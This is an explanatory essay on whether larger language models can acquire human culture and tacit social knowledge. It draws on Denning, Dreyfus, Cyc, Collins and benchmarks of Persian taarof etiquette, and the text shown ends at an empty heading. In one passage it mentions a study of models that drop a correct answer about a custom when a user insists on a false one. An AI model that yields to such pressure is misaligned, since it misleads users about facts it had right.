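# Can larger language models acquire human culture, values and social background?

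## What does it mean to say that scale cannot give a model culture?

The large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are computer programs that learn from an enormous body of human writing to predict which words come next, and use this ability to answer questions and hold conversations. For years their makers improved them largely by making them bigger, and people disagree about what further growth could add. The American computer scientist Peter Denning writes in *Turing's Mistake* (2027), which its publisher announced in 2026, that scaling up language models "will not enable them to acquire the embodied human knowledge we call culture."

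Denning uses "culture" broadly. The publisher's announcement, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, lists values, norms, judgements, histories, communities, moods and even the dynamics of power or care. A person can learn a fair amount of Iranian history by reading, but it is much less clear what it would mean to acquire a community or a mood that way. Denning is pessimistic because he thinks most of the knowledge behind our words is never written down and depends on having a body. Whether that is a good reason depends partly on what "scaling up" changes in a model and partly on what "acquire" means.

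### How a model is made

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. These strengths are the model's parameters, and even a small model of the mid-2020s has several billion. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers feed the network a vast amount of text and have it predict what comes next. When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the next one more accurate. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

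Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour. Denning and the philosopher B. Scot Rousse describe a common version of it in a column for Communications of the ACM. People score the model's replies to sample questions, a second network learns to predict those scores, and developers use its predictions to adjust the model so that it gives replies people like better. Developers also train on worked examples, and sometimes on written principles. No one has to write a rule about how guests behave at dinner at any stage. If a model handles guests well, the ability comes from patterns in the text, or from the ratings and examples that followed.

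Scaling up a language model means increasing its parameters, its training data and the computation used to train it. A model a hundred times larger would still learn about dinner parties only from data, not by attending them.

Developers can also change more than a model's size. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from larger models alone. Someone could therefore accept Denning's sentence about ever larger networks as written and still hold that a model of modest size could pick up a good deal of culture through the right post-training.

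### The other terms

Culture here means the practices, norms, values, history and shared assumptions that members of a group learn from one another. Researchers who test language models have no agreed definition of it. *Culture is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025) surveyed 57 papers and found that 36% used nationality as a stand-in for culture, and that about 37% conceded that their stand-in was too limited. A score for "Iranian culture" therefore usually measures performance on whatever list of foods, customs or survey answers the researchers could collect.

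A social norm is a shared, mostly unwritten standard of how to behave in a given situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) notes that people start early in life to learn their community's norms, adopt them and enforce them on others. The same encyclopedia's *Social Norms* (2011) describes the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, in which people follow a norm because they expect others to follow it and believe that others think they should. A norm therefore differs from a common habit, such as the entry's example of brushing one's teeth in the morning, which people do whether or not their neighbours do.

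Tacit knowledge is what people know how to do, or take for granted, without being able to put it fully into words. Denning's example is a virtuoso violinist who cannot tell a pupil how to produce the sound. The background is the unstated assumptions and practices that let members of a culture make sense of words and actions. People tend to notice it when somebody violates it. Denning and Rousse imagine a waiter at an expensive restaurant who talks like a cashier at a late-night burger counter. Diners would find this jarring even if nothing he said was false or rude. Embodied means depending on a living body that senses, acts and has needs.

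### The guest who says no

*Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models* (Sakhaeirad, Ma'manpoosh and Hemmat, 2026) introduces *taarof*, the Persian system of ritual politeness, with the example of a guest who refuses an Iranian host's food twice and accepts on the third offer. The paper remarks that any child raised in the culture finds this sequence obvious. A language model could "acquire" this piece of culture in three senses. It could describe the custom, act suitably within it, or belong to the group whose custom it is.

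Describing the custom takes information, and text can carry much of it. A system has this information if it can state the rule on request, predict what a particular guest will do next, and say when the rule doesn't apply. For example, if an employee brings the chief executive a special tea from her own culture, the executive may give offence by declining it.

It is easy to credit a model with even this modest achievement too early. Sakhaeirad and colleagues wrote paired statements for 81 Persian customs, one in which somebody keeps the custom and one in which somebody breaks it. The model Gemma3-12B accepted 92% of the proper behaviours but rejected only 31% of the violations. Some models approved both of standing up when elders arrive and of staying seated for comfort. A test with only the first half of each pair would have made them look well informed. It also helps to test whether a model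 keeps a correct answer when a user contradicts it, for example by insisting that Iranian guests accept offers at once. *The Culture Within* (2026) examines why models abandon correct answers when given a false norm like this.

Zhou and colleagues have a deeper worry, that writing about a group records what people say about the group. For example, some Midwestern Americans do call fizzy drinks "pop", but this is also a stereotype about Midwesterners. Zhou and colleagues argue that systems that harvest such statements can learn only stereotypes. That seems too strong for *taarof*, where the stereotype and the practice overlap a good deal, but it is a reason to compare a model's description with what guests do.

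**Acting suitably** demands more, because nobody announces that the occasion calls for *taarof*. The system has to recognize this from the setting, decline gracefully, and stop declining at the right moment. Testing this ability requires giving the system the guest's role repeatedly, in varied company, and letting people who grew up with the custom decide what counts as suitable.

*We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 450 role-play scenes, 70% of which called for *taarof*, the Persian custom of ritual politeness, and the rest for directness. In a typical scene, a boss getting up for coffee asks an employee, "Do you want some coffee?", and the employee should first say no. When *taarof* was expected, the models replied appropriately in 34 to 42% of scenes, compared with 81.8% for native Persian speakers, 60.0% for people of Iranian heritage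 and 42.3% for non-Iranians. The models therefore did about as well as the non-Iranians, one of whom wrote "Excuse me? I said no!" when playing a guest whose host kept offering chocolate after a couple of refusals.

A model can also give a suitable reply but explain it badly. When a female colleague offered to share her lunch, GPT-4o correctly declined, but explained that sharing food would be improper given their genders, which has nothing to do with the custom. One correct refusal is therefore much weaker evidence than several across scenes that differ in the relevant ways.

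A model can know a cultural rule and still break it. In *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked models directly about taboos from 77 countries and territories, such as giving a Chinese man a green hat, which hints that his wife is unfaithful. They then put the same taboos into innocent-looking requests that never mentioned a prohibition. In English, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 70.9% of the direct questions correctly but gave an offensive or harmful reply to 87.0% of the disguised requests. Those requests were designed as traps, so the 87.0% doesn't show how often such replies occur in ordinary use, and guessing can raise scores on yes-or-no questions like the direct ones. Even so, the gap between knowing a taboo and respecting it is clear. Sakhaeirad and colleagues report a similar drop, averaged over seven small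 models, from 76.7% on factual questions to 55.4% on social situations. Part of that drop may come from the change of subject, because their factual questions also covered history and geography.

A model can still come to act more suitably without becoming larger. When Gohari Sadr and colleagues wrote their scenes in Persian instead of English, DeepSeek V3's score on the *taarof* scenes rose from 36.6% to 68.6% with no change to the model. They also trained Llama 3, which has eight billion parameters, on a few hundred examples of better and worse replies. Its score on scenes it had not seen rose from 37.2% to 79.5%, close to the native speakers' score. Those scenes came from the same collection as the training examples. Each lasted a single turn, so the study did not test whether the model could keep refusing until the third offer.

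The five models date from 2024. *TARAZ* (2026) compared fifteen models on written short answers. GPT-5 and Claude Opus did best on two sets of questions about Persian culture, but every model did poorly on a third set about Iranian social norms.

**Belonging** to a culture, by contrast, involves being answerable for breaking its norms. Suppose an Iranian guest, distracted and hungry, takes the food at the first offer. She may feel embarrassed, her host may think a little less of her, and her mother may mention it later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a theory by Geoffrey Brennan and three co-authors that this accountability is what separates norms from other regular behaviour.

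A norm can bind people even when they do not visibly comply with it. The same entry describes a study of the Ik, a people suffering from famine, who hunted alone and took care to avoid receiving gifts. Their efforts to avoid having to reciprocate show that the norm of reciprocity still bound them.

To belong to a culture, a system would need a standing among people that let them hold it to the culture's norms, and it would need something to lose. Evidence of this would come from the months and years after it broke a norm, and would include whether hosts took offence at the system itself, whether its reputation suffered, and whether any of this affected how things went for it. Denning and Rousse observe that when a language model causes damage, people currently blame its designers. A model can write a gracious apology, but that is only another example of acting suitably. People disagree about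 what could show that anything matters to a model.

### Knowing how to wink

Not everyone would agree that belonging adds anything. The anthropologist Ward Goodenough, whom Geertz quotes to disagree with, defined a society's culture as all the knowledge and beliefs a person needs to "operate in a manner acceptable to its members." By that definition, a complete set of rules for passing as a native would fully describe the culture, and a model that reliably passed would have acquired it.

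The best-known reply comes from another anthropologist, Clifford Geertz, in *Thick Description*. He borrows a story from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle about two boys who each contract the right eyelid. One has a twitch and the other is winking at a friend. A camera would record no difference, but the winker is sending a particular message to a particular person under a code they share. Geertz says that you can't wink without knowing how to, but that it is a mistake to conclude that knowing how to wink *is* winking. A third boy, practising in front of a mirror, moves his eyelid in the same way but is only rehearsing. A model that declines imaginary coffee in a role-play looks much like this third boy.

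Geertz's view of culture does not fit easily with Denning's, though. Denning calls culture a kind of *knowledge* that humans carry in their bodies and machines lack. Geertz holds that culture is public and does not exist in anyone's head, just as a Beethoven quartet is not the players' knowledge of how to play it. If Geertz is right, it is a mistake to look for the missing knowledge inside the model, and one should ask instead whether people treat what the model does as taking part in their common life.

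### What a test can settle

A perfect score on all 450 scenes in the *taarof* study would show that a model's replies suit the occasion, but it would not refute the claim that the model does not belong to the culture, because that claim is not about its replies. Someone who thinks models cannot belong to a culture therefore has no reason to predict that they will fail tests of etiquette, and citing such failures as proof is needlessly risky. By that reasoning, a few hundred training examples brought Llama 3 most of the way to membership in Iranian society. Test scores don't determine whether people belong either, since the native speakers in the study missed nearly a fifth of the scenes and are still members of their culture.

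Denning's own statements fall on both sides of this distinction. Right after the sentence about culture, he says that language models will not attain the objective of the Turing test, which he describes as machine thought indistinguishable from human thought. In the test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by written conversation, so this sounds like a prediction about performance. Yet in the column with Rousse he had already allowed that some of these machines can pass the test. The two statements are consistent if passing means fooling the judge and the objective is something more, which fooling a judge does not show. But on that reading, a conversation could no longer refute the prediction.

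Denning's practical warning is that machines cannot read the context people leave unspoken, and that making them reliably follow human intentions may therefore be impossible. We can observe whether a model picks up on unspoken context, as Gohari Sadr and colleagues did with coffee and chocolate, and a model could do this well without belonging to any culture.

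## Why do critics think scaling cannot work?

Denning's sentence about ever larger networks is the conclusion of an argument that he has developed since 2022, partly with co-authors. He does not set it out in steps, but it comes to this:

1. Competence in a culture rests on a background that nobody has put into words.
2. Nobody can encode what nobody has put into words.
3. A model learns only from what somebody has encoded.
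4. A larger model only fits the same kind of record more closely.

Critics conclude that making a model larger will not give it the social background. Their claim that models lack knowledge is stronger than a doubt about whether models can belong to a culture. If the argument is sound, a model of any size should also make mistakes when it describes a culture or has to act appropriately within it.

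### How Denning builds the argument

In *The Context Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a column for Communications of the ACM, Denning and the defence analyst John Arquilla asked why AI systems fail in settings their designers did not foresee. One of their examples is a drone strike during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan in August 2021. By their account, an algorithm flagged a car approaching the airport as likely to be carrying a suicide bomber. The human operator had doubts but no time to pursue them, and the strike killed an innocent family. Denning and Arquilla think the operator's doubts came from something in the context that the algorithm had no way to detect.

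Critics trace such failures to what philosophers call a "background of obviousness", which communities pass down through practices and stories without ever stating it. Social norms and the sense of what is relevant both come from this background. They reason that because nobody has stated it, nobody can capture it as rules, and so it is not obvious to a machine, which has only what its designers have encoded as stored data.

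Denning and Rousse applied the same reasoning to language models in 2024. They argue that a model can only draw inferences from texts, and that people are mostly unaware of their tacit knowledge and cannot write about it. They therefore conclude that it "seems unlikely" that a model could infer what nobody has recorded. They add that many people live in circumstances where they cannot express themselves, so their knowledge is missing from the texts.

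By 2026 Denning no longer hedged. *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach* lists five domains of tacit knowledge that he says elude machine learning: common sense, everyday dealings with other people and the environment, feelings and perceptions, performance skills, and social and historical culture. He argues that all five face what he calls the representation problem. A computer can work only on data and instructions in a physical form it can recognise, and he says tacit knowledge resists being put into such a form. He also thinks the background has no bottom, because every assumption rests on earlier conversations, which rest on still earlier ones.

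Denning then states the claim about scale in a single sentence and does not defend it separately, presumably because it seems to need no defence. If the background is missing from the data, a larger network trained on that data will not learn it.

### Rules, relevance and the Cyc project

Most of the critics' case is older than language models. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the AI of his day, in which programmers wrote explicit rules for manipulating symbols. He argued that people are already in a situation where some things matter and others don't, rather than first meeting bare facts and then working out what they mean. In his view, people's purposes depend on their bodies and needs, and growing up in a culture gives those needs a definite form.

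A program that has only facts and rules must determine which of them are relevant. Experts cannot tell it how, because, as Denning and Arquilla summarise Dreyfus, even an expert who can state a rule cannot say how she knows that it applies. Adding a second rule about when to use the first does not solve the problem, because the program must then determine when the second rule applies. "Decline food when your host offers it" is a decent rule for an Iranian guest, but somebody still has to notice that the employee's special tea is an exception.

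The computer scientist Terry Winograd came to a similar view from inside the field. Around 1970 he had written SHRDLU, a program that obeyed typed commands about a simulated world of toy blocks. The approach did not extend to anything like ordinary life, and he lost faith in it. In *Understanding Computers and Cognition*, Winograd and Fernando Flores (1986) drew on the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, for whom prejudice can cause error but is also necessary for interpreting anything. They concluded that "our implicit beliefs and assumptions cannot all be made explicit."

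Winograd and Flores complained that computers designed in the rationalistic tradition of philosophy and engineering could only treat knowledge as acquiring and manipulating facts. *A More General Critique of AI* summarises this tradition as assuming that reality exists independently of any observer and that thinking consists of manipulating mental representations of it.

Douglas Lenat made the opposite bet in 1984, when he began Cyc, a project to type common sense into a computer by hand. In *CYC* (1995), he agreed with the critics that print leaves out the most basic knowledge, because stating it would confuse or insult the reader. For example, you have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. By 1995 his team had spent a person-century on the work and entered about a million such statements. One was a rule of manners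 that drivers need not make eye contact during a conversation.

The statements held only in certain contexts. For example, you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts. During heart surgery you can see the heart, and in total darkness you can see neither. Lenat's team responded by sorting statements into hundreds of contexts, such as a wedding, a camping trip and a business meeting. But something then has to determine which context applies, which is the same problem Dreyfus raised.

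Denning puts the total at 25 million entries after 40 years. Yuxi Liu, in *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), counts about 30 million, which took $200 million and 2,000 person-years, and reports that the breakthrough Lenat kept predicting never came. Cyc did have some uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how it spotted a possible case of insider dealing by inferring that two people who had once sat next to each other at work must know each other.

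Denning says that Cyc "validated" the view that people cannot articulate much of what makes them experts. This goes a little too far, since a project like Cyc could also fail because it had too few facts or poor methods for finding the right ones. Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, offered a better explanation in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988). They argued that when researchers try to write out a child's understanding of how liquids and solids behave, the result either takes more common sense to understand or becomes too complicated to believe a child has it in mind. The brothers suggested that children instead learn to recognise typical cases by playing with liquids and solids for years, and that people might learn their way around the social world the same way.

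If the Dreyfus brothers are right, Cyc failed because nobody can list the background. Its failure doesn't show whether a machine could learn the background from examples, because Lenat chose not to try machine learning at the start. He thought statistics could not determine whether "they" means the police or the demonstrators in "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence." Current language models, which learn from statistical patterns in text, handle such sentences routinely.

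### Unstated knowledge in the record

In Denning's argument, to "encode" something can mean to state it, as Lenat's team did with peanut butter. It can also mean to record something that varies with it, as a tape recording captures an accent the speaker could not describe.

If encoding something means stating it, then by definition nobody can encode what nobody has put into words, but a model can learn from more than what people have encoded. For example, English speakers say "a big red ball" and hardly ever "a red big ball", and most of them could not explain why. A model can still learn the order of adjectives because nearly everyone who writes English follows it.

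If encoding means recording, a model does learn only from what people have encoded, but that may include much unspoken knowledge. The argument seems valid only because "encode" changes its meaning between the second premise and the third.

Information theory can make this more exact. Let B be the background of a culture, T the text that its members have written, and M a model trained on that text. If the model has no access to B except through T, a standard theorem called the data processing inequality gives

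I(B; M) ≤ I(B; T)

where I(X; Y) measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The critics are right that there is a ceiling here, and enlarging the model does not raise it. But the ceiling depends on how much the text varies with the background, and a text can vary with the background without stating any of it. A novelist may never write that people lower their voices in a hospital ward at night, and still have her characters whisper there. To show that scale is hopeless, the critics would need I(B; T) to be close to zero, and "nobody has stated it" does not establish that.

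In *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)*, Martin and Williams (2025) argue that Dreyfus overlooked a way for chess computers to use experts' moves even if the experts couldn't explain them. He expected any shortcut in chess to rely on rules that experts could state. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, stored 700,000 grandmaster games. When it reached a position from one of those games, it checked which move the grandmaster had played, how often others had played it, how strong those players were and how their games had ended. It gave a bonus to moves that scored well, and sometimes played one without calculating ahead.

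Critics can reasonably reply that chess is unusually well recorded. The written record of a game lists every move, while an account of a dinner leaves out most of the pauses and glances. People also tend to write down what surprises them, so text may cover the most obvious parts of a culture worst. And if many people never get to write, as Denning and Rousse say, models will be able to learn less from text about some cultures than about others. These are serious worries, but they are about *how much* of the background gets into text, and only evidence can settle that.

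A more radical reply is that the background is not information at all. Dreyfus and Dreyfus suggest that it may be a combination of skills and practices with no content that anyone could represent. But these skills must affect what people say and do, or they could not explain anybody's competence, and whatever affects what people say can show up in what they write. The reply is stronger as a point about belonging, because a record of a skill can help a model give suitable answers without the model sharing the way of life that the skill is part of.

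Denning's violinist example also makes the problem look harder than it is for conversation. A recording captures the sound but not the arm and finger movements needed to play. A guest's polite refusal, however, consists largely of words, which a language model both learns from and produces.

Denning expects artificial neural networks to develop a tacit knowledge of their own, which humans will be unable to understand. This is in tension with the representation problem, because it means a computer can hold knowledge that nobody has articulated. He therefore needs another reason why none of it could be knowledge of human culture.

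### From written rules to learned networks

Dreyfus argued against written rules, but he never claimed that his argument ruled out every machine. In a note in his 1972 book, he allowed that a sufficiently complex neural network might be able to learn. He also observed that people learn the least rule-bound activities from well-chosen examples, which is roughly how developers now train models.

*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) proposes an explanation for why skills are hard to put into words, using the example of a cut between two bones. The best wrist angle depends on the width of the gap, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force applied so far, which depends on the earlier wrist angle. The paper concludes that this continuous dependence makes the skill impossible in principle to write down. But its mathematics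 comes from an account of how neural networks compute. If the explanation is right, it counts against Cyc's lists of sentences and gives no reason to think that a network's adjustable connections could not hold the skill.

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defines it, meaning implicitly represented rules that causally affect a system's behaviour. This requires much less than Denning's embodied knowledge, but it would be enough for describing a culture and perhaps for acting suitably within it.

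The critics therefore needed a new argument against learned systems, and Dreyfus and Dreyfus had supplied one in 1988. A network has learned something useful only if it generalises, which means treating new cases as the same type as its examples. But any set of examples fits many types. The sequence 1, 2, 4 can continue with 8, if each number doubles, or with 7, if the steps grow by one. People mostly agree on which continuation is reasonable, but a network may not share their judgement. Its designers can restrict the generalisations it makes, but then it relies on their intelligence and will fail in contexts they did not plan for. The brothers suggest that a network may have to share our needs, desires and emotions, and have a humanlike body that can be injured, to generalise as people do.

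This is the critics' best argument, and the *taarof* study offers a small example. GPT-4o was right to decline a colleague's lunch, but it did so on grounds of gender, apparently misjudging what type of situation it was in. The same reasoning would lead to the wrong answer if the colleagues were of the same sex.

Even so, the brothers qualify their conclusion with a "perhaps", and it is less compelling for language models than for the small networks of 1988. A language model learns from text written by people who have bodies, needs and a sense of what is reasonable. When it predicts a continuation that no person would have written, training pushes it towards the one a person did write. It could therefore learn many human judgements of similarity without sharing what produced them. The worry still applies to situations unlike any in its training text.

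Denning and Arquilla also object that a learned network's internal rules stay fixed once training ends, and that retraining is too slow for a situation that is changing now. But a network's behaviour can change while its parameters stay fixed. DeepSeek V3, for example, did far better at *taarof* when the scenes were in Persian, without any retraining. The critics could answer that Persian text is a very obvious cue, and that people notice a change of situation from much subtler ones.

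### More data of the same kind

The remaining premise is that a larger model only fits the same kind of record more closely. This is true if the kind of record stays fixed, but developers keep changing it. Denning and Rousse themselves mention that developers sometimes train a model further on users' responses to its replies. From these responses, the model can learn something about how people react that it could not learn from a library of books. Developers can also add recordings of speech and video, which preserve some of the pauses and glances.

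Denning could say that these are different remedies and that his sentence was about larger networks. That is a fair reading, and some of the evidence supports it. Llama 3 came close to native speakers on *taarof* after a few hundred new examples, with no increase in size. But read this way, the premise implies only that size is the wrong thing for developers to change. It gives no reason to think that models cannot acquire the background.

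A larger model can also learn more by fitting the same text more closely. A small model might learn that guests in Persian stories refuse food, while a larger one might also learn from rarer passages when they accept at once. A larger model has a better chance of picking up faint traces of the background, but no model of any size can find the background if the text holds no trace of it. The premise about scale therefore adds little to the argument.

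The critics can still argue that a model can match what people write more closely without matching how they live more closely, which is in line with Zhou and colleagues' worry about stereotypes.

### The critics' record of predictions

In his 1965 report on AI, Dreyfus wrote that one particular chess program had lost to a ten-year-old beginner, in a game played in October 1960. In 1997 he was reported in Newsweek as saying that no computer would ever beat a ten-year-old, a claim Martin and Williams traced to that sentence. Popular accounts also have him declaring that computers would never play good chess, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett said so to the BBC in 2017.

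Dreyfus's actual claims were more careful, though still too pessimistic. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and Dreyfus was right to doubt it. A table in his 1972 book lists chess and go as "uncomputable games", by which he meant that a computer could play them in principle but could not in practice work through all the possible moves. He called it an empirical question how far programs using rules of thumb could get. But he also wrote that the best program of the time seemed to have stopped improving, and that this was to be expected given the limitations of digital computers.

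The day after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, Dreyfus said on television that he had held from the beginning that computers could, in principle, play world-champion chess. This was accurate as a statement about what was possible in principle, but he left out that he had expected progress to stall.

The same table contains a worse error. It lists "None" as the kind of program that could translate a natural language, but people now use machine translation every day. In Dreyfus's defence, the systems that succeeded learn from examples, and he was writing about programs that follow hand-written rules.

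Denning and Arquilla cannot make the same defence, because they specifically concluded in 2022 that neural networks are unlikely to perform at the level of human experts. Their own column mentions a counterexample, AlphaGo's defeat of the world champion at go. They credit the win to superior searching, but AlphaGo used neural networks to guide its search.

The conclusion looks less plausible now. In July 2025, language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. The contestants are gifted school pupils, but the problems are new each year, and solving them takes a sense of which approach is promising.

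In both the forecast and the claim about culture, the critics infer that a machine cannot learn to do something because people cannot explain how they do it. That inference has now failed in go and in competition mathematics, where people rely heavily on judgement, which is a reason to trust it less about manners or values.

The critics' argument could still turn out to be right about culture. Mathematics has an unusually full written record, and a proof is correct whoever writes it, while a suitable reply at dinner depends on who is at the table. A reviewer of Dreyfus's book in The New York Review of Books thought AI's slow early progress was less informative than Dreyfus's general reasons for expecting failure. AI's successes deserve the same caution, because doing well in mathematics doesn't show that a model can tell when to stop refusing an offer of tea.

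## Can a model learn from text what people never spell out?

The philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up tacit knowledge in the remark "We know more than we can tell", which Denning and Rousse quote in their column for Communications of the ACM. One of his examples was a familiar face. Most people can pick out a friend in a crowd, but few could describe the friend well enough for a stranger to do it. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), Polanyi noted that the police had begun showing witnesses pictures of noses, mouths and other features, which witnesses who could not describe a face could use to put together a likeness. People can therefore sometimes pass on knowledge that they cannot put into words.

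Writing can carry traces of knowledge that nobody states. For example, a novelist may have characters whisper in a hospital ward without explaining that people are expected to be quiet there. How much a model can learn from these traces depends partly on why the knowledge went unstated.

### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

The sociologist Harry Collins, who has spent decades studying how scientists pass on their skills, divides tacit knowledge into three kinds.

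*Relational* tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could put into words but don't. They may be keeping a secret, assume that everyone already knows, or not realise what a newcomer is missing. An Iranian host could tell a foreign guest to refuse an offer twice before accepting, but this may not occur to her until the guest has accepted at once. All knowledge of this kind can in principle be written down, and somebody often does so, for example in advice to foreigners.

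*Somatic* tacit knowledge is what people hold in their bodies, such as how to balance on a bicycle. Physicists can write down how a rider must steer to stay upright, but nobody can apply the formula while wobbling. Collins puts this down to the limits of human bodies and brains, since a fast enough machine could use the formula. Text can carry a description of the skill, and even the physics, without enabling any reader to ride. (Whether robots can learn such skills is a separate question.)

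*Collective* tacit knowledge is the tacit knowledge a society holds. Collins's example is riding a bicycle in traffic, which requires a sense of what drivers and pedestrians expect. These expectations differ between countries and change over time, and people keep up with them by living among others. Collins considers collective tacit knowledge the hardest kind of tacit knowledge for a machine to acquire, and it is the kind closest to what Denning calls culture. Text can convey it only to the extent that people's writing varies with what their society expects.

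Most customs mix the three kinds of tacit knowledge. In *taarof*, knowing how many times to refuse is relational, knowing the right tone and gestures is partly somatic, and sensing that two friends are close enough to skip the ritual is collective.

### How word counts can reveal a rule

Imagine 1,000 sentences that each mention either a library or a stadium, and either whispering or shouting. None of them contains a rule about how to behave in a library. The counts below are invented.

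| | "whispered" | "shouted" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "library" | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| "stadium" | 60 | 840 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

"Shouted" is nine times as common as "whispered" in the whole collection, so the raw counts misleadingly suggest that people in libraries shout more than they whisper. If the verb had nothing to do with the place, "whispered" would appear in 10% of the library sentences, which is 10 sentences. It appears in 40, four times as many.

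Linguists often express this comparison as a score called pointwise mutual information:

PMI(x, y) = log₂ [ P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y)) ]

Here P(x, y) is the share of sentences containing both words, and P(x) and P(y) are the shares containing each one. A positive score means that two words occur together more often than chance would predict, and a negative score means less often. The four scores are:

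- "whispered" and "library": log₂ [0.04 / (0.1 × 0.1)] = log₂ 4 = 2
- "shouted" and "library": log₂ [0.06 / (0.9 × 0.1)] ≈ −0.58
- "whispered" and "stadium": log₂ [0.06 / (0.1 × 0.9)] ≈ −0.58
- "shouted" and "stadium": log₂ [0.84 / (0.9 × 0.9)] ≈ 0.05

The scores clearly link whispering with libraries, although nobody wrote that the two go together. The average of the four scores, weighted by how often each pair occurs, is the mutual information between verb and place. This is the same quantity, I(X; Y), that limits how much a model can learn from text. Here it is about 0.05 bits, so one sentence reveals very little about libraries, but a model trains on billions of sentences.

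To predict these sentences well, a language model has to raise its probability for "whispered" from 10% to 40% when the sentence is about a library, although it does not store a table like this one. The PMI score is the logarithm of that fourfold increase. A model can also extend the pattern to new cases. "Archive" appears near many of the same words as "library", so a model may also give "whispered" a higher probability in sentences about archives, even if its training text rarely mentions whispering there.

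So far this shows only what people do, which includes things no norm governs, such as yawning in a library. But writers also record some of what happens when somebody breaks a norm. When someone shouts in a library, heads turn, the librarian glares and the culprit apologises. A model that predicts such passages well has to treat a shout differently from a yawn.

### When the obvious goes unmentioned

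In the example, writers mentioned whispering as readily as shouting, but a quiet voice in a library is so ordinary that few people would bother to mention it. If everyone behaves as before but writers leave out most of the whispering in libraries, so that the 40 sentences become 5, the score for "whispered" and "library" falls from 2 to about 0.2. The score for "shouted" and "library" rises to almost zero, so the counts barely reflect a rule that people still follow.

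Researchers call this problem reporting bias. Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme, who described it in 2013, found that "murdered" appeared far more often than "exhaled" in a very large body of text. A program that used such counts to estimate how often events happen would rate murder as more common than breathing.

Reporting bias is a more serious problem for models than unstated background assumptions, because it also affects indirect evidence. More data of the same kind doesn't remove it. If writers mention only one in every eight whispers, a trillion sentences will underreport whispering as much as a thousand do.

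But a larger collection also contains more of the unusual passages where someone had a reason to state the obvious, such as those in children's books, etiquette guides and travellers' letters home, and more stories about people who broke unstated rules. So even when counts are biased, other parts of the text can contain good evidence, and a model that uses whole passages may find it.

A study of customer support gives some idea of how much unstated skill ordinary text contains. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 agents at a company that was gradually introducing an AI assistant. The assistant suggested replies during chats with customers. It had learned from records of earlier chats which replies tended to work, so nobody needed to ask the best agents to explain what they did. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems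 per hour on average. New and less skilled agents gained the most, while the best agents gained little speed and the quality of their work fell slightly.

This is what we would expect if the assistant had learned some of the best agents' unwritten practices and passed them on. But part of the gain may have come from finding technical information faster. Chat-based customer support is also an unusually favourable case, because the written record contains nearly everything the agent did.

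### Learning from talk alone

Collins's own experience gave him reason to think that people can learn a great deal through talk. He spent decades among physicists who search for gravitational waves and learned to discuss their physics with them, though he did none of it himself. He calls this ability interactional expertise, meaning fluency in a group's language without the ability to do its work. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (Collins, 2024), he goes as far as saying that in some senses "language contains practice".

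Collins tests for this expertise with imitation games, in which a member of a group questions another member and an outsider pretending to be one. In 2006, he played the outsider, and nine gravitational-wave researchers compared his written answers with those of a real physicist. Seven could not tell which was which, and two picked Collins as the physicist.

One skilled sociologist is a small sample, but Collins and his colleagues found something similar with colour-blind people. Colour-blind people did well at passing as people with normal colour vision, but people with normal vision did badly at passing as colour-blind. This is probably because colour-blind people have heard others talk about colours all their lives, while most other people have rarely heard anyone describe being colour-blind.

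Collins notes that the game is informative only for groups that share tacit knowledge. Anyone could pass as a shoelace wearer just by lying, because shoelace wearers don't know anything that other people don't.

People blind from birth offer a stricter test, because they have never seen any colour. Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues compared blind and sighted adults in *Shared Understanding of Color among Sighted and Blind Adults* (2021). The blind participants were less likely to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red, but they reasoned about colour much as the sighted participants did. Both groups thought two bananas or two stop signs would probably be the same colour, while two cars might well not be, and they gave similar explanations.

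The blind participants understood how colour works better than they knew the colour of a banana. Reporting bias could help explain this, since sighted people have little reason to tell each other that bananas are yellow.

In *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?*, the AI researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas (2022) compares language models to Helen Keller, the American writer who was deaf and blind. He quotes her description of pink as like "a baby's cheek, or a gentle southern breeze", alongside a reply from LaMDA, an early Google chatbot, claiming to love the smell of the desert after rain. LaMDA could not smell, but he points out that it had a rich set of associations that came, like Keller's associations with colour, from language and through it from other people's experiences.

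Unlike a model trained only on text, Keller had touched cheeks and felt breezes, so she could connect what people told her about pink to sensations of her own. The blind participants could hear and touch, and Collins could watch the physicists he talked to. These cases show that talk can add a great deal to other experience, but we have to test models to learn whether talk is enough by itself.

### Passing as a Finn

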